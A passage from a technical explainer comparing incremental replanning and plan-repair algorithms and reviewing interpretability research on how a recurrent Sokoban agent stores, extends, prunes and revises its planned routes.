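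D* Lite cannot preserve the old route because it stores distances and works out a route from them. If the experimenter let it search once after the east reopened and before B1 closed, the distances in the two runs would already be identical, and no trace of the different earlier plans would remain. A network with a high score for work saved may likewise be reusing something like a map rather than a plan.

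If D* Lite's code were changed slightly to break ties in favour of its previous route, run A would still end at lower–upper, but run B would end at lower–lower. Inherited content would rise from 0 to +1/2, while the number of expansions and the route length would stay the same.

Expansions also have no direct equivalent in a recurrent network that updates all its cells at once. If such a network recomputed every cell's lookahead value in each iteration, distance information would take ten iterations to travel from G2 to A2 from a blank state. With the old distances in place, one iteration would raise A1 to 11 and turn the route towards A3. This 90% saving would be close to D* Lite's, but it would reflect how far the information had to travel rather than how many cells needed correction.

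### How large the savings are

In larger grids, the savings depend on what the experimenter counts. Koenig and Likhachev generated 50 grids with 40% of the cells blocked, then changed each grid 500 times, altering 1% of the cells each time. A* averaged 284.0 expansions per change and LPA* 25.6, a saving of 91%. But LPA* has to look up neighbouring values to find its disagreements. The saving falls to 80% when the count includes every time a program read or changed a cell.

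It also matters which from-scratch program is used. In *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, Koenig and Likhachev (2005) simulated robots that discovered obstacles as they crossed grids of 129 by 129 cells. The averages below cover 500 grids with randomly placed obstacles.

| Program | Expansions | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| A*, searching from the goal | 17,096 | 10.55 ms |
| A*, searching from the robot | 8,722 | 7.29 ms |
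| D*, the older program that D* Lite simplifies | 2,138 | 4.28 ms |
| D* Lite | 2,856 | 2.82 ms |

D* Lite makes 83% fewer expansions than A* searching from the goal, but only 67% fewer than A* searching from the robot. It takes 73% and 61% less planning time, respectively. The older D* expands fewer cells than D* Lite but takes longer, so the number of expansions alone does not rank the programs correctly by speed.

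Reusing old results can also take more work than starting over. IDM Lab's _Demonstration of Lifelong Planning A* (Java Applet)_ lets users close and open cells and compare LPA* with A*. After some changes LPA* expands no cells, but it can expand more than A*, especially when the change is close to the start. A closure there can invalidate the distances of most cells beyond it, and the program may have to expand each of them twice, once to discard the old value and once to set the new one. Hernandez, Baier and colleagues (2012), in *Position Paper: Incremental Search Algorithms Considered Poorly Understood*, report that repeated A* also appears to run faster than D* Lite on easy problems, where the agent reaches the goal after only a few searches. A program that reuses its old results every time can therefore still have a work-saved score near or below zero.

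### Keeping the old plan on purpose

LPA* and D* Lite guarantee a route as short as a fresh search would find. Programs that adapt plans of actions usually give up that guarantee. Some users also want the old plan's content kept for its own sake. For instance, workers who have already prepared for one schedule would rather change two steps than switch to a new schedule of equal length.

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) compares the worst-case difficulty of adapting an old plan with that of making a new one. Nebel and Koehler found that reuse offers no provable gain in efficiency. It can be strictly harder than planning from scratch if the program must keep as much of the old plan as possible, because the program then can't settle for any plan that works. These results cover only the worst case, so reuse may still save work on ordinary problems.

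*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Derivation Replay in Partial-order vs State-space Planning* (Ihrig and Kambhampati, 1994) shows that reusing an old plan can either reduce or increase search. The programs replayed the decisions that had led to an old plan, then extended the result to cover an additional goal. In an artificial domain, the steps for the new goal had to be interleaved with the old ones. One planner, SNLP, could insert steps anywhere. On 30 problems with four goals each, it visited 577 search nodes with replay and 1,204 without. Another, NOLIMIT, could add steps only at the end of the plan, so it had to undo much of what it had replayed. It visited 5,324 nodes with replay and 1,533 without, a work-saved score of about −2.5.

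The amount of old content that survives needs its own measure. Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina (2006), in *Plan Stability: Replanning versus Plan Repair*, count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

D(old, new) = actions in the old plan but not in the new + actions in the new plan but not in the old

A lower D means a more stable plan. In the grid, replacing upper–upper with lower–upper removes four moves and adds four, so D is 8. Replacing upper–upper with lower–lower gives a D of 16. Fox and colleagues found that repair produced new plans faster than replanning, and with fewer revisions. Like high raw overlap, a low D can arise because the task allows few different plans, so the comparison with replanning is essential.

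### Three repair programs compared in 2024

Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning*, compared three programs for hierarchical plans. In such a plan, a general task such as travelling to another city breaks down into smaller tasks and finally into actions, forming a tree. The programs differ in what they do when an action fails:

- IPyHOPPER simulates the rest of the plan to find the next failure. It looks for a new way to carry out the smallest task around that failure and moves up the tree only if every option there fails. It then simulates what follows and makes further repairs if necessary.
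- SHOPFixer also repairs the smallest affected part of the tree. It records in advance which actions depend on which facts, so it can detect a distant failure without simulating every step.
- Rewrite turns the repair into a new planning problem, whose solution must begin with the actions already carried out. An ordinary planner then solves that problem from scratch.

For example, a traveller may take a bus to the railway station and find it closed. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer can abandon the rail journey and plan a flight. Rewrite finds no repair, because no valid plan for the whole trip contains both a bus to the station and a bus to the airport.

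Goldman and colleagues tested the programs on 70 problems from three domains: planetary rovers, satellites and a manufacturing task called Openstacks. For each problem, they generated 50 random disturbances and gave every program the same original plan and disturbances. They measured how often each program found a repair and how long it took.

IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer repaired every satellite plan, while Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%, depending on the problem. Rewrite failed there because it defines a repair more strictly, not because it ran out of time. On the harder rover problems, IPyHOPPER failed in 97 of 1,000 cases, 78 of them because it reached the 300-second limit. On the last rover problem, it repaired only 24% of the cases, while SHOPFixer repaired all of them. In Openstacks, SHOPFixer and Rewrite repaired every plan, and IPyHOPPER missed a few. IPyHOPPER was generally fastest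 on the easier problems, but SHOPFixer performed better as the problems became harder.

Rewrite was the slowest method in all three domains, which Goldman and colleagues attribute to its planning everything again, including the steps already taken. They advise caution about this result because the method's inventors had not yet tried to make it efficient and the comparison used a new implementation. The study shows which repair methods succeed and how quickly. It did not count how many old actions each repair kept or include an ordinary planner free to ignore the old plan, so it provides neither a work-saved score nor an inherited-content score.

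### What each program would score

The scores below follow from how the programs work, assuming that the old and new problems leave some free choices and that the two runs in a transplant test have carried out the same actions so far.

| Program | Work saved | Inherited content |
|---|---|---|
| A* from scratch | 0 | 0 |
| LPA* or D* Lite with a fixed tie-breaking rule | usually above 0, sometimes below | 0 |
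| D* Lite with ties broken in favour of the old route | about the same | above 0 if the old choices are still among the best |
| IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer | often above 0, with no guarantee | above 0 where they keep parts that the task did not force |
| Rewrite | about 0 or below | about 0 for the actions still to come |

Two runs of Rewrite that have executed the same actions face the same new problem, whatever they had planned to do next, and the planner's own preferences determine the remaining steps. Rewrite may still look like the most conservative of these programs because its output must contain everything done so far. An experimenter who included executed steps when computing D would therefore attribute stability to the old plan when it comes from the agent's history.

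## A Sokoban agent whose stored plan is erased between moves

What a planner keeps from an earlier search is harder to see in a trained network's weights than in the code of D* Lite. An experimenter can instead remove part of the network's state and measure what the agent can no longer do. In their work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased a Sokoban agent's stored plan, leaving only what it had computed very recently. The agent then solved fewer than half as many levels as before.

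A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor squares, boxes and targets, and the agent has to get every box onto a target. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by moving into it. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and measure 10 by 10 squares, including an outer ring that is always wall, which leaves an 8 by 8 playing area. In the version Taufeeque and colleagues used for training, the agent gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

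The agent sees the whole board, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The current board therefore contains everything needed to work out a solution, and an agent could in principle compute a new plan before every move. The game doesn't require a stored plan, so if this agent depends on one, the reason is how its network works.

### Three layers applied three times per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC network to test whether an agent could learn to plan from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure. DRC(3,3) has three layers and applies all of them three times per environment step. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion steps of training.

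Each layer keeps two sets of numbers, a hidden state h and a cell state c. Both consist of 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for each square of the board. On a 10 by 10 board, the three layers together carry 3 × 2 × 32 × 100 = 19,200 numbers. To update them, a layer first computes four further sets of numbers, called gates and labelled i, j, f and o. The gates depend on the board, the hidden state of the layer below and the layer's own previous hidden state. The layer then computes

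c(new) = f · c(old) + i · j

h(new) = o · tanh(c(new))

The old cell state enters only through the term f · c(old), whereas the old hidden state affects all four gates. Most information from the past can therefore pass through h.

The bottom layer receives the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick, in place of input from a layer below. One environment step thus runs through nine layers in sequence. A small output network then uses the top layer to select a move, and the whole state carries over to the next step.

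Guez and colleagues point out that a ResNet, a deep network without a recurrent state, cannot save partly finished planning for the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained one for comparison. A probe could read future box movements from it with an F1 score of 84.5, but its plans were no better late in an episode than at the start because it computed each one from scratch. The ResNet had more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3) but solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3).

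### Channels that hold the planned moves

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels across the three hidden states and sorted them by what strong activity at a square corresponds to. In some channels, that strong activity is negative.

| Group | Channels | What activity at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
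| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | mainly where the targets are |
| No label | 21 | no clear pattern |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a box-down channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a box-right channel on the next two. An experimenter can read the route from these channels without training a probe. The channels also influence behaviour. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of trials.

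Some path channels mainly represent moves within the next ten steps, and others represent moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels let the network store two different moves for the same square. Suppose one box must cross a square going right, and another must later cross it going down. A short-term channel holds the rightward move and suppresses the short-term channel for moving down, while a long-term channel already holds the downward move. Once the agent has pushed the first box through, the suppression ends and the downward move passes into the short-term channel, so the network doesn't need to find it again.

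The network also deletes moves from the plan as the agent carries them out. After a push, the new observation shows the agent and the box one square further along. The weights that detect them there produce activity of the opposite sign to the plan's, which cancels the entry for the move just made. If a box has five pushes left, the next push removes one entry and leaves the other four. This edits the existing plan, but it removes only moves the agent has completed, not the unmade moves in an abandoned plan.

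The network computes a new hidden state at every tick, and the four remaining entries of the plan survive because the weights reproduce them from the previous hidden state. On a 40 by 40 board, far larger than any in training, this copying was too weak, so activity faded along the route and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the plan lasted long enough for the agent to solve that level.

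### Plans that grow over several moves

A network that stores its plan can also keep working on it from one step to the next. Researchers test this with thinking steps, in which the agent stays where it is and the network receives the same board again. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) at the start of each of 1,000 episodes. As the ticks went by, the moves their probes decoded matched the agent's later behaviour better. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found the same rise in accuracy, and their decoded routes also became longer.

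A bad plan can still match the agent's later behaviour if the agent follows it, so the share of levels solved is a separate check on plan quality. Six thinking steps raised that share from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. Guez and colleagues had earlier measured a similar gain of about 5% on medium levels with up to ten extra steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the success rate levelled off or fell slightly after six steps.

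The extra time seems to help by preventing early mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have them. In one such level, it pushed a box towards its target and blocked the way for another. With six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both.

The agent also gains time on its own by sometimes walking in a cycle, returning to the same square without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. A cycle leaves the board exactly as it was, so an agent that carried no state between steps would keep circling unless it chose moves at random. DRC breaks out because the state it carries has changed during the cycle.

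When the agent cycles back to an earlier position, the situation is similar to comparing two states on the same input, except that the later state has also had more computation. If the agent then leaves the cycle, this shows that the carried state matters, but not whether it matters because of the particular plan it held.

During cycles on hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 on other steps at the same stage of an episode. The claim that plans change 60% faster in cycles rests on this difference. But plans also had a lower F1 score at the start of a cycle, 51.13 compared with 68.13 elsewhere, so they had more room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains are almost equal, at 2.0% per step in cycles (0.96/48.87) and 1.9% elsewhere (0.60/31.87).

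A similar problem affects plan length, which grew by 2.03 squares per step in cycles and 1.37 outside them. The agent pushes no boxes during a cycle, so it deletes no box moves from the plan. It does delete box moves outside cycles, which could account for some of the difference.

Better evidence that cycles provide time for planning comes from replacing them. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also stopped the agent just before a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, its moves for at least the next 30 steps were the same as those it had made after the cycle. They also trained agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As this penalty shrank, standing still replaced much of the walking in cycles, while the total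 number of steps spent on either stayed roughly constant.

### How far a path can grow in one environment step

The agent benefits from continuing an unfinished plan, but the network might still be fast enough to rebuild a finished one before each move. Its layers limit how fast that can happen. A layer computes each square's new value from the three-by-three block of squares around it, so information moves at most one square per layer. In one environment step, a path can therefore grow from one end by

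3 layers × 3 ticks × 1 square = 9 squares

Since paths grow from both boxes and targets, the two ends together could cover 18 squares. The part of the network that first processes the board, combined with the first layer, covers a nine-by-nine block, so it reaches four squares in each direction instead of one. This raises the limit to 4 + 8 = 12 squares from each end, or 24 in total. A box that crosses the whole playing area from corner to corner without a detour needs only 14 pushes. By this calculation, one environment step could be enough to lay out most routes.

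In practice, the network is much slower. In one 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues observed planned paths extending 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps, or 1.75 to 2.5 squares per step from each end and 3.5 to 5 in total. One reason is that a path grows only in layers with a channel for its direction, and only two of the three layers have dedicated channels for upward pushes. Competition between possible paths also takes time. After completing a box's route, the network still has to turn it into a route for the agent and then extract the next move.

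At the observed speed, the network would take four or five environment steps to build a route of 16 pushes from scratch. If it keeps the route after the first push, it only has to delete one entry and maintain the other 15. It could plausibly rebuild a route of four or five pushes before every move, but not a route of 16. This estimate comes from one level larger than those in training, so the speed may differ on ordinary boards.

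The network also has a faster way to send information across the board. At each tick, it takes the average and maximum of each channel over all squares and sends a weighted combination of them to every square. The next-action channels use this to spread the chosen move across the whole board. The signal can indicate that a channel is active somewhere, but it doesn't contain the position of each active square, so it could influence planning far away but can't lay out a winding route by itself. The limit of one square per layer applies to extending a path step by step, not to every effect of one part of the board on another.

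A network with more layers can compute a whole plan in one pass. In one environment step, the ResNet runs the board through 27 layers and DRC runs it through nine, and the ResNet's blocks are slightly larger. The ResNet solves more than half of the medium levels, which shows that recomputing the plan before every move is a workable way to play Sokoban.

### Erasing what the path channels have accumulated

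The erasure test measures how much DRC itself depends on keeping its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues chose a set of hidden-state channels and set their earlier values to zero. They then recomputed those channels from the previous observation and let the network continue with the recomputed values. The other channels kept their usual contents. In symbols, let t count environment steps, and let p be the chosen channels, q the rest of the state, x the observation and G the three ticks of one environment step. Normally,

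(p(t), q(t)) = G(p(t−1), q(t−1), x(t))

The test replaces p(t−1) with the values that the chosen channels would have if they had been empty one step earlier:

p̃(t−1) = the p part of G(0, q(t−2), x(t−1))

The chosen channels can then no longer build up a plan over many steps. They still contain whatever one environment step can produce, so their values are more like those seen in training than zeros would be. Counting the current step, the agent has about two steps to build a path, which would cover 7 to 10 squares of a route at the speeds observed on the larger board.

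The test used medium-difficulty levels. The decreases below are relative to the untreated network's success rate of 76.6%, and the last column applies them to that rate.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | about 32% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% | about 45% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | about 69% |

Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing 37 other channels. Performance still fell by 10.5% when the other channels were erased, so they also carry something useful between steps. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is mostly short-term information, along with some state used for choosing moves.

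Without its stored plan, DRC solves far fewer levels than the ResNet, which never has one. The ResNet learned to play without a carried state, while DRC came to rely on spreading its planning over several steps. DRC's 32% solve rate is close to the 28.1% that Taufeeque and colleagues report for DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick per step.

The choice of levels probably makes the fall look larger than it would be in ordinary play. Guez and colleagues created the medium set by training a DRC(1,1) network whose state they reset at every step, then keeping only the levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. That network had solved about 95% of the easier levels, so the medium set excludes many levels that an agent can solve without memory. The set doesn't test memory alone, because the small network also did much less computation per move than DRC(3,3).

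The test could also underestimate how much the agent relies on its stored plan. It intervenes on channels of the hidden state, but Taufeeque and colleagues note that the cell state looks very similar. If the cell state kept a copy of the plan, some of the plan would have survived the erasure. The test could also overestimate this reliance, because some of the damage may come from giving the network an immature plan in the middle of an episode, which rarely happened in training.

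### Why replacing the whole state by its average says less

In a cruder intervention, Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced a component in all three layers with its average value at the first tick of every environment step. Replacing the cell state lowered performance by 21.28%, while replacing the hidden state lowered it by 100%, so the agent solved no levels.

Averaging the i, j or o gates also caused a 100% fall, although those gates help compute the new state and store nothing between steps. A complete failure can therefore mean that the intervention broke the computation, whether or not it also removed a plan, so the second figure doesn't show that the agent depends entirely on its memory. The hidden state contains the positions of targets and the next action as well as the planned routes, and averaging it disrupts all of them.

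The smaller fall for the cell state is also easy to misread as evidence that the network ignores its past, which Taufeeque and colleagues caution against. Most information from earlier steps reaches the gates through the hidden state, so the network can keep its plan when the cell state is averaged. The single-step erasure avoids both problems by giving freshly computed values to the channels that hold the plan, while the rest of the network runs normally.

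### Relying on a plan and reusing a rejected one

The erasure result makes it unlikely that DRC computes a complete new plan before each move, but it doesn't establish that the network revises its plans. The treatment prevents the chosen channels from accumulating a plan, so the agent loses both the content of the old plan and the time spent building it. A path-independent network that needed five steps to reach its plan would also fail under this treatment. Erasing the plan once and then giving the agent enough thinking steps to recover would help separate the two effects.

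A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that the contents of a stored plan can affect the result. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and wrote partial versions of both into the network's starting state. When each route lacked its last two squares, the network completed both and settled on the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it settled on the shorter. The board was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the starting state. The experiment used only one level and handmade states, and neither route had failed when the run began.

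The erasure test removes both the route the agent is following and any remains of rejected routes, so we also can't tell from the 57.6% fall how much, if anything, those remains contributed. The agent does drop a route when Taufeeque and colleagues impose a worse plan with a probe and then stop editing. To find out whether the old route influenced the new one, they would need a second run that imposed the same first moves but a different continuation.

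## The Sokoban agent when a planned path hits a wall

The Sokoban agent also drops routes without outside editing, for instance when a path it is planning runs into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process in the weights of the DRC network. Negative activity appears at the wall and spreads back along the path, without emptying the path channels, until another direction becomes stronger at the last junction. The search then continues from there. Programmers call this backtracking. It looks like revision because it keeps part of a path and discards the rest, but it counts as revision here only if a different first attempt would have led to a different final plan.

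### How a path grows from both ends

The network starts paths by activating a few squares next to each box, in the directions the box could move, and a few next to each target, on the side from which a box could arrive. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these paths by passing activity from one square to its neighbour. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square.

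Take a channel for pushes to the right, and let x count the squares from left to right. In simplified form, each update computes

a_new(x) = w₀ · a(x) + w_f · a(x − 1) + w_b · a(x + 1) + b(x)

The first term preserves existing activity. The forward weight w_f carries activity in the direction of the push, so it lengthens a path that starts at a box. The backward weight w_b carries activity in the opposite direction, so it lengthens a path that starts at a target. The last term, b(x), is the board's contribution at that square. The real network spreads this sum over several gates and layers and limits the size of the result.

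Other kernels pass activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Paths would also run past their ends if nothing stopped them. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the kernels for rightward pushes spread activity onto the squares of the box and the target, where negative contributions from the board and from the target channels cancelled the excess.

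When two directions for moving a box are active on the same square, the network's short-term channels for those directions compete. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, so soon only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels do not compete this way. To test the mechanism, they built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels during the first environment step, and one suppressed the other within the next two. The downward channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the rightward ones, which breaks such ties. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

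These results go beyond what Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could detect with probes. They had found neither evidence that the network represents several plans at once nor a mechanism for deciding between them.

### How a wall weakens the path behind it

A wall makes the path channel negative on the wall's square. In the formula, if a(x + 1) is negative, the term w_b · a(x + 1) lowers a(x), which lowers a(x − 1) at the next update. The weights that lengthen a path when activity is positive therefore shorten it when activity is negative.

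As an invented example, let w₀ be 1/2, let w_f and w_b each be 1/4, and let b be 0 along the path. A long path whose squares all have value 1 then stays at 1. If its next square is a wall held at −1, the path square beside the wall falls to 0.5 after one update, 0.25 after two and about 0.09 after three. The square behind it stays at 1 after the first update, then falls to about 0.88 after the second and 0.75 after the third. The weakening moves back one square per update, so it takes many updates to reach a distant junction.

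At the junction, the path originally took one direction because it had the higher activity. Once the negative values have pulled that activity below the other direction's, the winner-takes-all mechanism favours the other direction. The path then grows along the new branch, and the part up to the junction can stay where it is.

### A dead end on a 20 by 20 board

Taufeeque and colleagues show the whole sequence on a level of 20 by 20 squares. One path grows forward from the box, and another grows backward from the target. The backward path passes through three points:

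1. At D1, it can continue upward or turn left. Because this path grows against the direction in which the box will travel, growing upward activates the box-down channel and growing left activates the box-right channel. The straight kernels are much stronger than the turning ones, so the path continues upward.
2. At D2, it meets a wall and turns, continuing in the box-right channel.
3. At D3, it meets another wall. One of the gates that compute the hidden state, the o gate, becomes strongly negative there, and the box-right channel becomes negative with it.

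The negative activity spreads from D3 towards D2 and weakens the box-down direction at D1. Forward kernels carry it because the box would reach D3 before D1, although the path itself grew through backward kernels. The left turn at D1 is then stronger, and the path grows that way until it meets the one from the box.

| Part of the plan | Before the dead end takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
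| Path growing from the box | present | kept, and joined to the other path |
| Target to D1 | present | kept |
| D1 up to D2 | dominant at the junction | suppressed |
| D2 to D3 | present | suppressed |
| D1 to the left | weak | grows until the two paths meet |

The network edits the path, but the example doesn't show that its final plan depends on an earlier one. The failed and successful branches both use the stretch from the target to D1. The board activates the squares beside the target at every tick, so a network that started over would produce the same stretch again. The example is also a single search on one board, starting from the ordinary state at the start of an episode.

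Resetting the network's state just after it had come to favor the left turn would test what the state contributes. The walls would be in the same places and the upward direction would again be stronger at D1, so the network would presumably explore D2 and D3 again. The first time, the path had run into D3 by step 5. A network that kept its state would avoid repeating that part of the search, but both networks should end on the same route, so the mechanism by itself predicts only a shorter search.

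The network seems to store the failure of the upward branch mainly as the changed balance at D1. Ginsberg's program stores reasons with the options it rules out, but the DRC channels have no obvious counterpart to these. If the wall at D3 disappeared after the network had settled on the left turn, the negative activity would lose its source, but the left direction could keep suppressing the upward one.

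### Changing the sign of the wall's activity

To check that the negative values cause the backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity on the wall squares near D3 positive by replacing it with its absolute value. The upward branch then survived, and the network tried to join the two paths through the wall. The sign of the activity at the wall therefore determines whether the network drops this branch.

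They repeated the intervention on transitions from 512 levels. They selected cases where a planned square's activity fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square had been negative in a path channel. They then made the neighbour positive and counted a success if the planned square no longer lost activity. This worked in 85.1% (±5.0 points) of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3 points) in short-term channels.

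Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to other uses of negative values in short-term channels. The winner-takes-all mechanism uses them to suppress rival directions, and the network uses them to avoid pushes that would leave a box stuck. A square that loses its activity for either reason need not recover when its neighbour turns positive. The researchers expect filtering out such cases to raise the short-term figure. Deleting moves the agent has just made may also produce mixed cases, since it too works through activity of the opposite sign.

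The intervention may also exaggerate how much of the pruning the negative neighbour causes, because it adds a positive contribution as well as removing the negative one. With a weight of 1/4, a neighbour at −0.8 contributes −0.2 to the planned square. Setting the neighbour to 0 would remove that contribution, while setting it to +0.8 replaces it with +0.2. If something else lowered the planned square by 0.15, the square would still fall with the neighbour at 0 but not at +0.8, and the case would count as a success. Repeating the test with the neighbour set to 0 would separate the two effects.

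Both versions test how one square affects the next, but not whether the network then chooses a different route or whether anything from the discarded branch affects that choice.

### When the plan can't get out of a wrong path

The network solves the level with D1 to D3 at 20 by 20 squares but fails on the same layout at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It has a similar limit on zig-zag levels, in which the agent must push boxes through a series of vertical lanes. It solves these up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones, however many thinking steps Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) allow it.

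The main cause is that activity fades along long paths. Negative activity travels through the same kernels, so it should fade too. If so, negative activity from a dead end far beyond a junction may never weaken the direction that led there, and the network would keep the blocked path in its plan.

The amplification by 1.2 that let the network solve the 40 by 40 level also let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. Stronger amplification could do harm. When Taufeeque and colleagues used a factor of 1.4 on the 40 by 40 level, the plan formed a closed loop. The network could no longer backtrack to explore other paths, and activity on the remaining squares changed chaotically at each step. Elsewhere in the same work, they report that a factor of 1.4 lets the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, so it is unclear at what point amplification becomes harmful.

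A rough calculation suggests why loops are a hazard. If each square passes on 90% of its activity (an invented figure), a loop of eight squares returns 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the original activity, which then dies out. Multiplying by 1.4 makes each square pass on 126%, so the loop returns more than six times the original activity. The gates cap this growth, but negative activity would still have to overcome positive activity that is renewed on every round. Even a factor of 1.2 would make the loop return 1.85 times the original activity, so the helpful setting may not be far from the harmful one.

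When the network is stuck in a loop, its old state may have a large effect and only a harmful one. Resetting that state would test this. If the amplified network then found the route, the stored state would have caused the loop, but if it fell into the same loop again, the weights and the board would be enough to explain the failure.

### Two unfinished routes in the starting state

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the influence of stored paths more directly with two handwritten routes, one of 13 moves on the left and one of 7 on the right. The table shows how much of each route they wrote into the starting state.

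| Left route already written | Right route already written | Route the network chose |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 13 moves | 5 of 7 moves | left, 13 moves |
| 10 of 13 moves | 5 of 7 moves | right, 7 moves |

In the first run, the straight kernels gave the left route higher activity at the target, so the winner-takes-all mechanism removed the shorter route. In the second run, the left route was one square longer and lost.

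A single stored move changed the outcome on the same board, so the later plan depended on the network's stored state. The winning route also included the moves the experimenters had written into it, so parts of the stored plan survived.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network selects whichever valid route it completes first, without separately selecting for shortness. This is usually the shorter route because a path grows only one square per layer, but a longer route can be completed first if it has a head start in the network's state.

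An abandoned route could influence a later plan in the same way. If part of it still held positive activity when the board changed, it would start with an advantage over routes that the network had to build from nothing. If it held negative activity, the network might avoid squares that had become usable again. The experiment doesn't test this, because neither written route had failed.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses for no apparent reason. An effect of one stored move in one level could partly reflect that sensitivity, so the experiment needs repeating on many boards, with the longer route on different sides.

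### Routes that change as the plan forms

Bush and colleagues studied a separately trained DRC agent and read its plans with probes, so their examples show how routes change but not which kernels change them. Their agent had the same three layers and three ticks but was trained for 250 million steps rather than 2 billion. Taufeeque and colleagues found extension kernels in four other networks they had trained independently, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of them, so the agent Bush and colleagues studied likely uses a similar mechanism.

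In one level designed by Bush and colleagues, the agent first plans to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get to the left of it for the next push or reach another box and target. Over the following ticks, the decoded plan changes to a longer route that leaves the corridor free. In another level, the agent plans for three ticks to push two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can't go anywhere else, and during the fourth and fifth ticks the other box gets a new target. The network doesn't always resolve such conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) show a level in which their agent keeps trying to put two boxes on one target.

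Another set of levels shows how new results can overturn an early choice. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The agent starts next to the first box, but pushing it straight onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, from the shortest corridors to the longest, to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

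In examples with 14-square corridors, the agent at first planned the fatal push. During the thinking steps, its planned path grew back from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan for the first box, dropping the fatal push and keeping the path through the corridor. Three extra thinking steps for 12 extra squares suggest that the path grew by about four squares per environment step, though the thresholds are too coarse for a precise estimate.

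In all these levels, the first plan was an intermediate stage of the computation, and a network restarted from the same blank state would go through it again.

### Walls that appear and disappear

In five levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route after the first step of the episode. Each time, the probes showed a new route over the following steps. In one level, the agent had planned to push the central box straight down to a target. After the wall appeared, it planned to push the box left, down and then right.

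The new routes are legal and suit the changed board, but both revision and recomputation would produce such routes. The missing control is an episode that starts with the wall already in place and the agent and boxes where they were when the wall appeared in the original episode. If the agent reached the same route in the same number of ticks in the control, the earlier plan would have made no difference.

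Bush and colleagues also removed a wall in each of five levels, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept its longer plan in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. The winner-takes-all mechanism could cause this, because a finished route suppresses other directions on the box's square, and a newly opened route would have to overcome that suppression. The wall disappeared after the first or second step in the levels where the agent switched, and after the second or third where it did not. That fits the idea that a more finished plan is harder to replace, but five levels are far too few to establish it.

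In the two cases where the plan didn't change, the agent kept to the detour even though the board no longer gave a reason for it. If the agent would take the shorter route when started afresh on the opened board, its old state must be what keeps it on the longer one. A fresh run would have to confirm this, since the agent might have chosen the detour anyway. It is also possible that the state still represents the missing wall and the agent is planning around it. Even if the old plan does persist, the agent was still following it in both cases, and a plan it had abandoned might be easier to replace.

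### Writing plans into the state

Bush and colleagues steered their agent onto longer routes by adding probe vectors to the cell state. They used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box.

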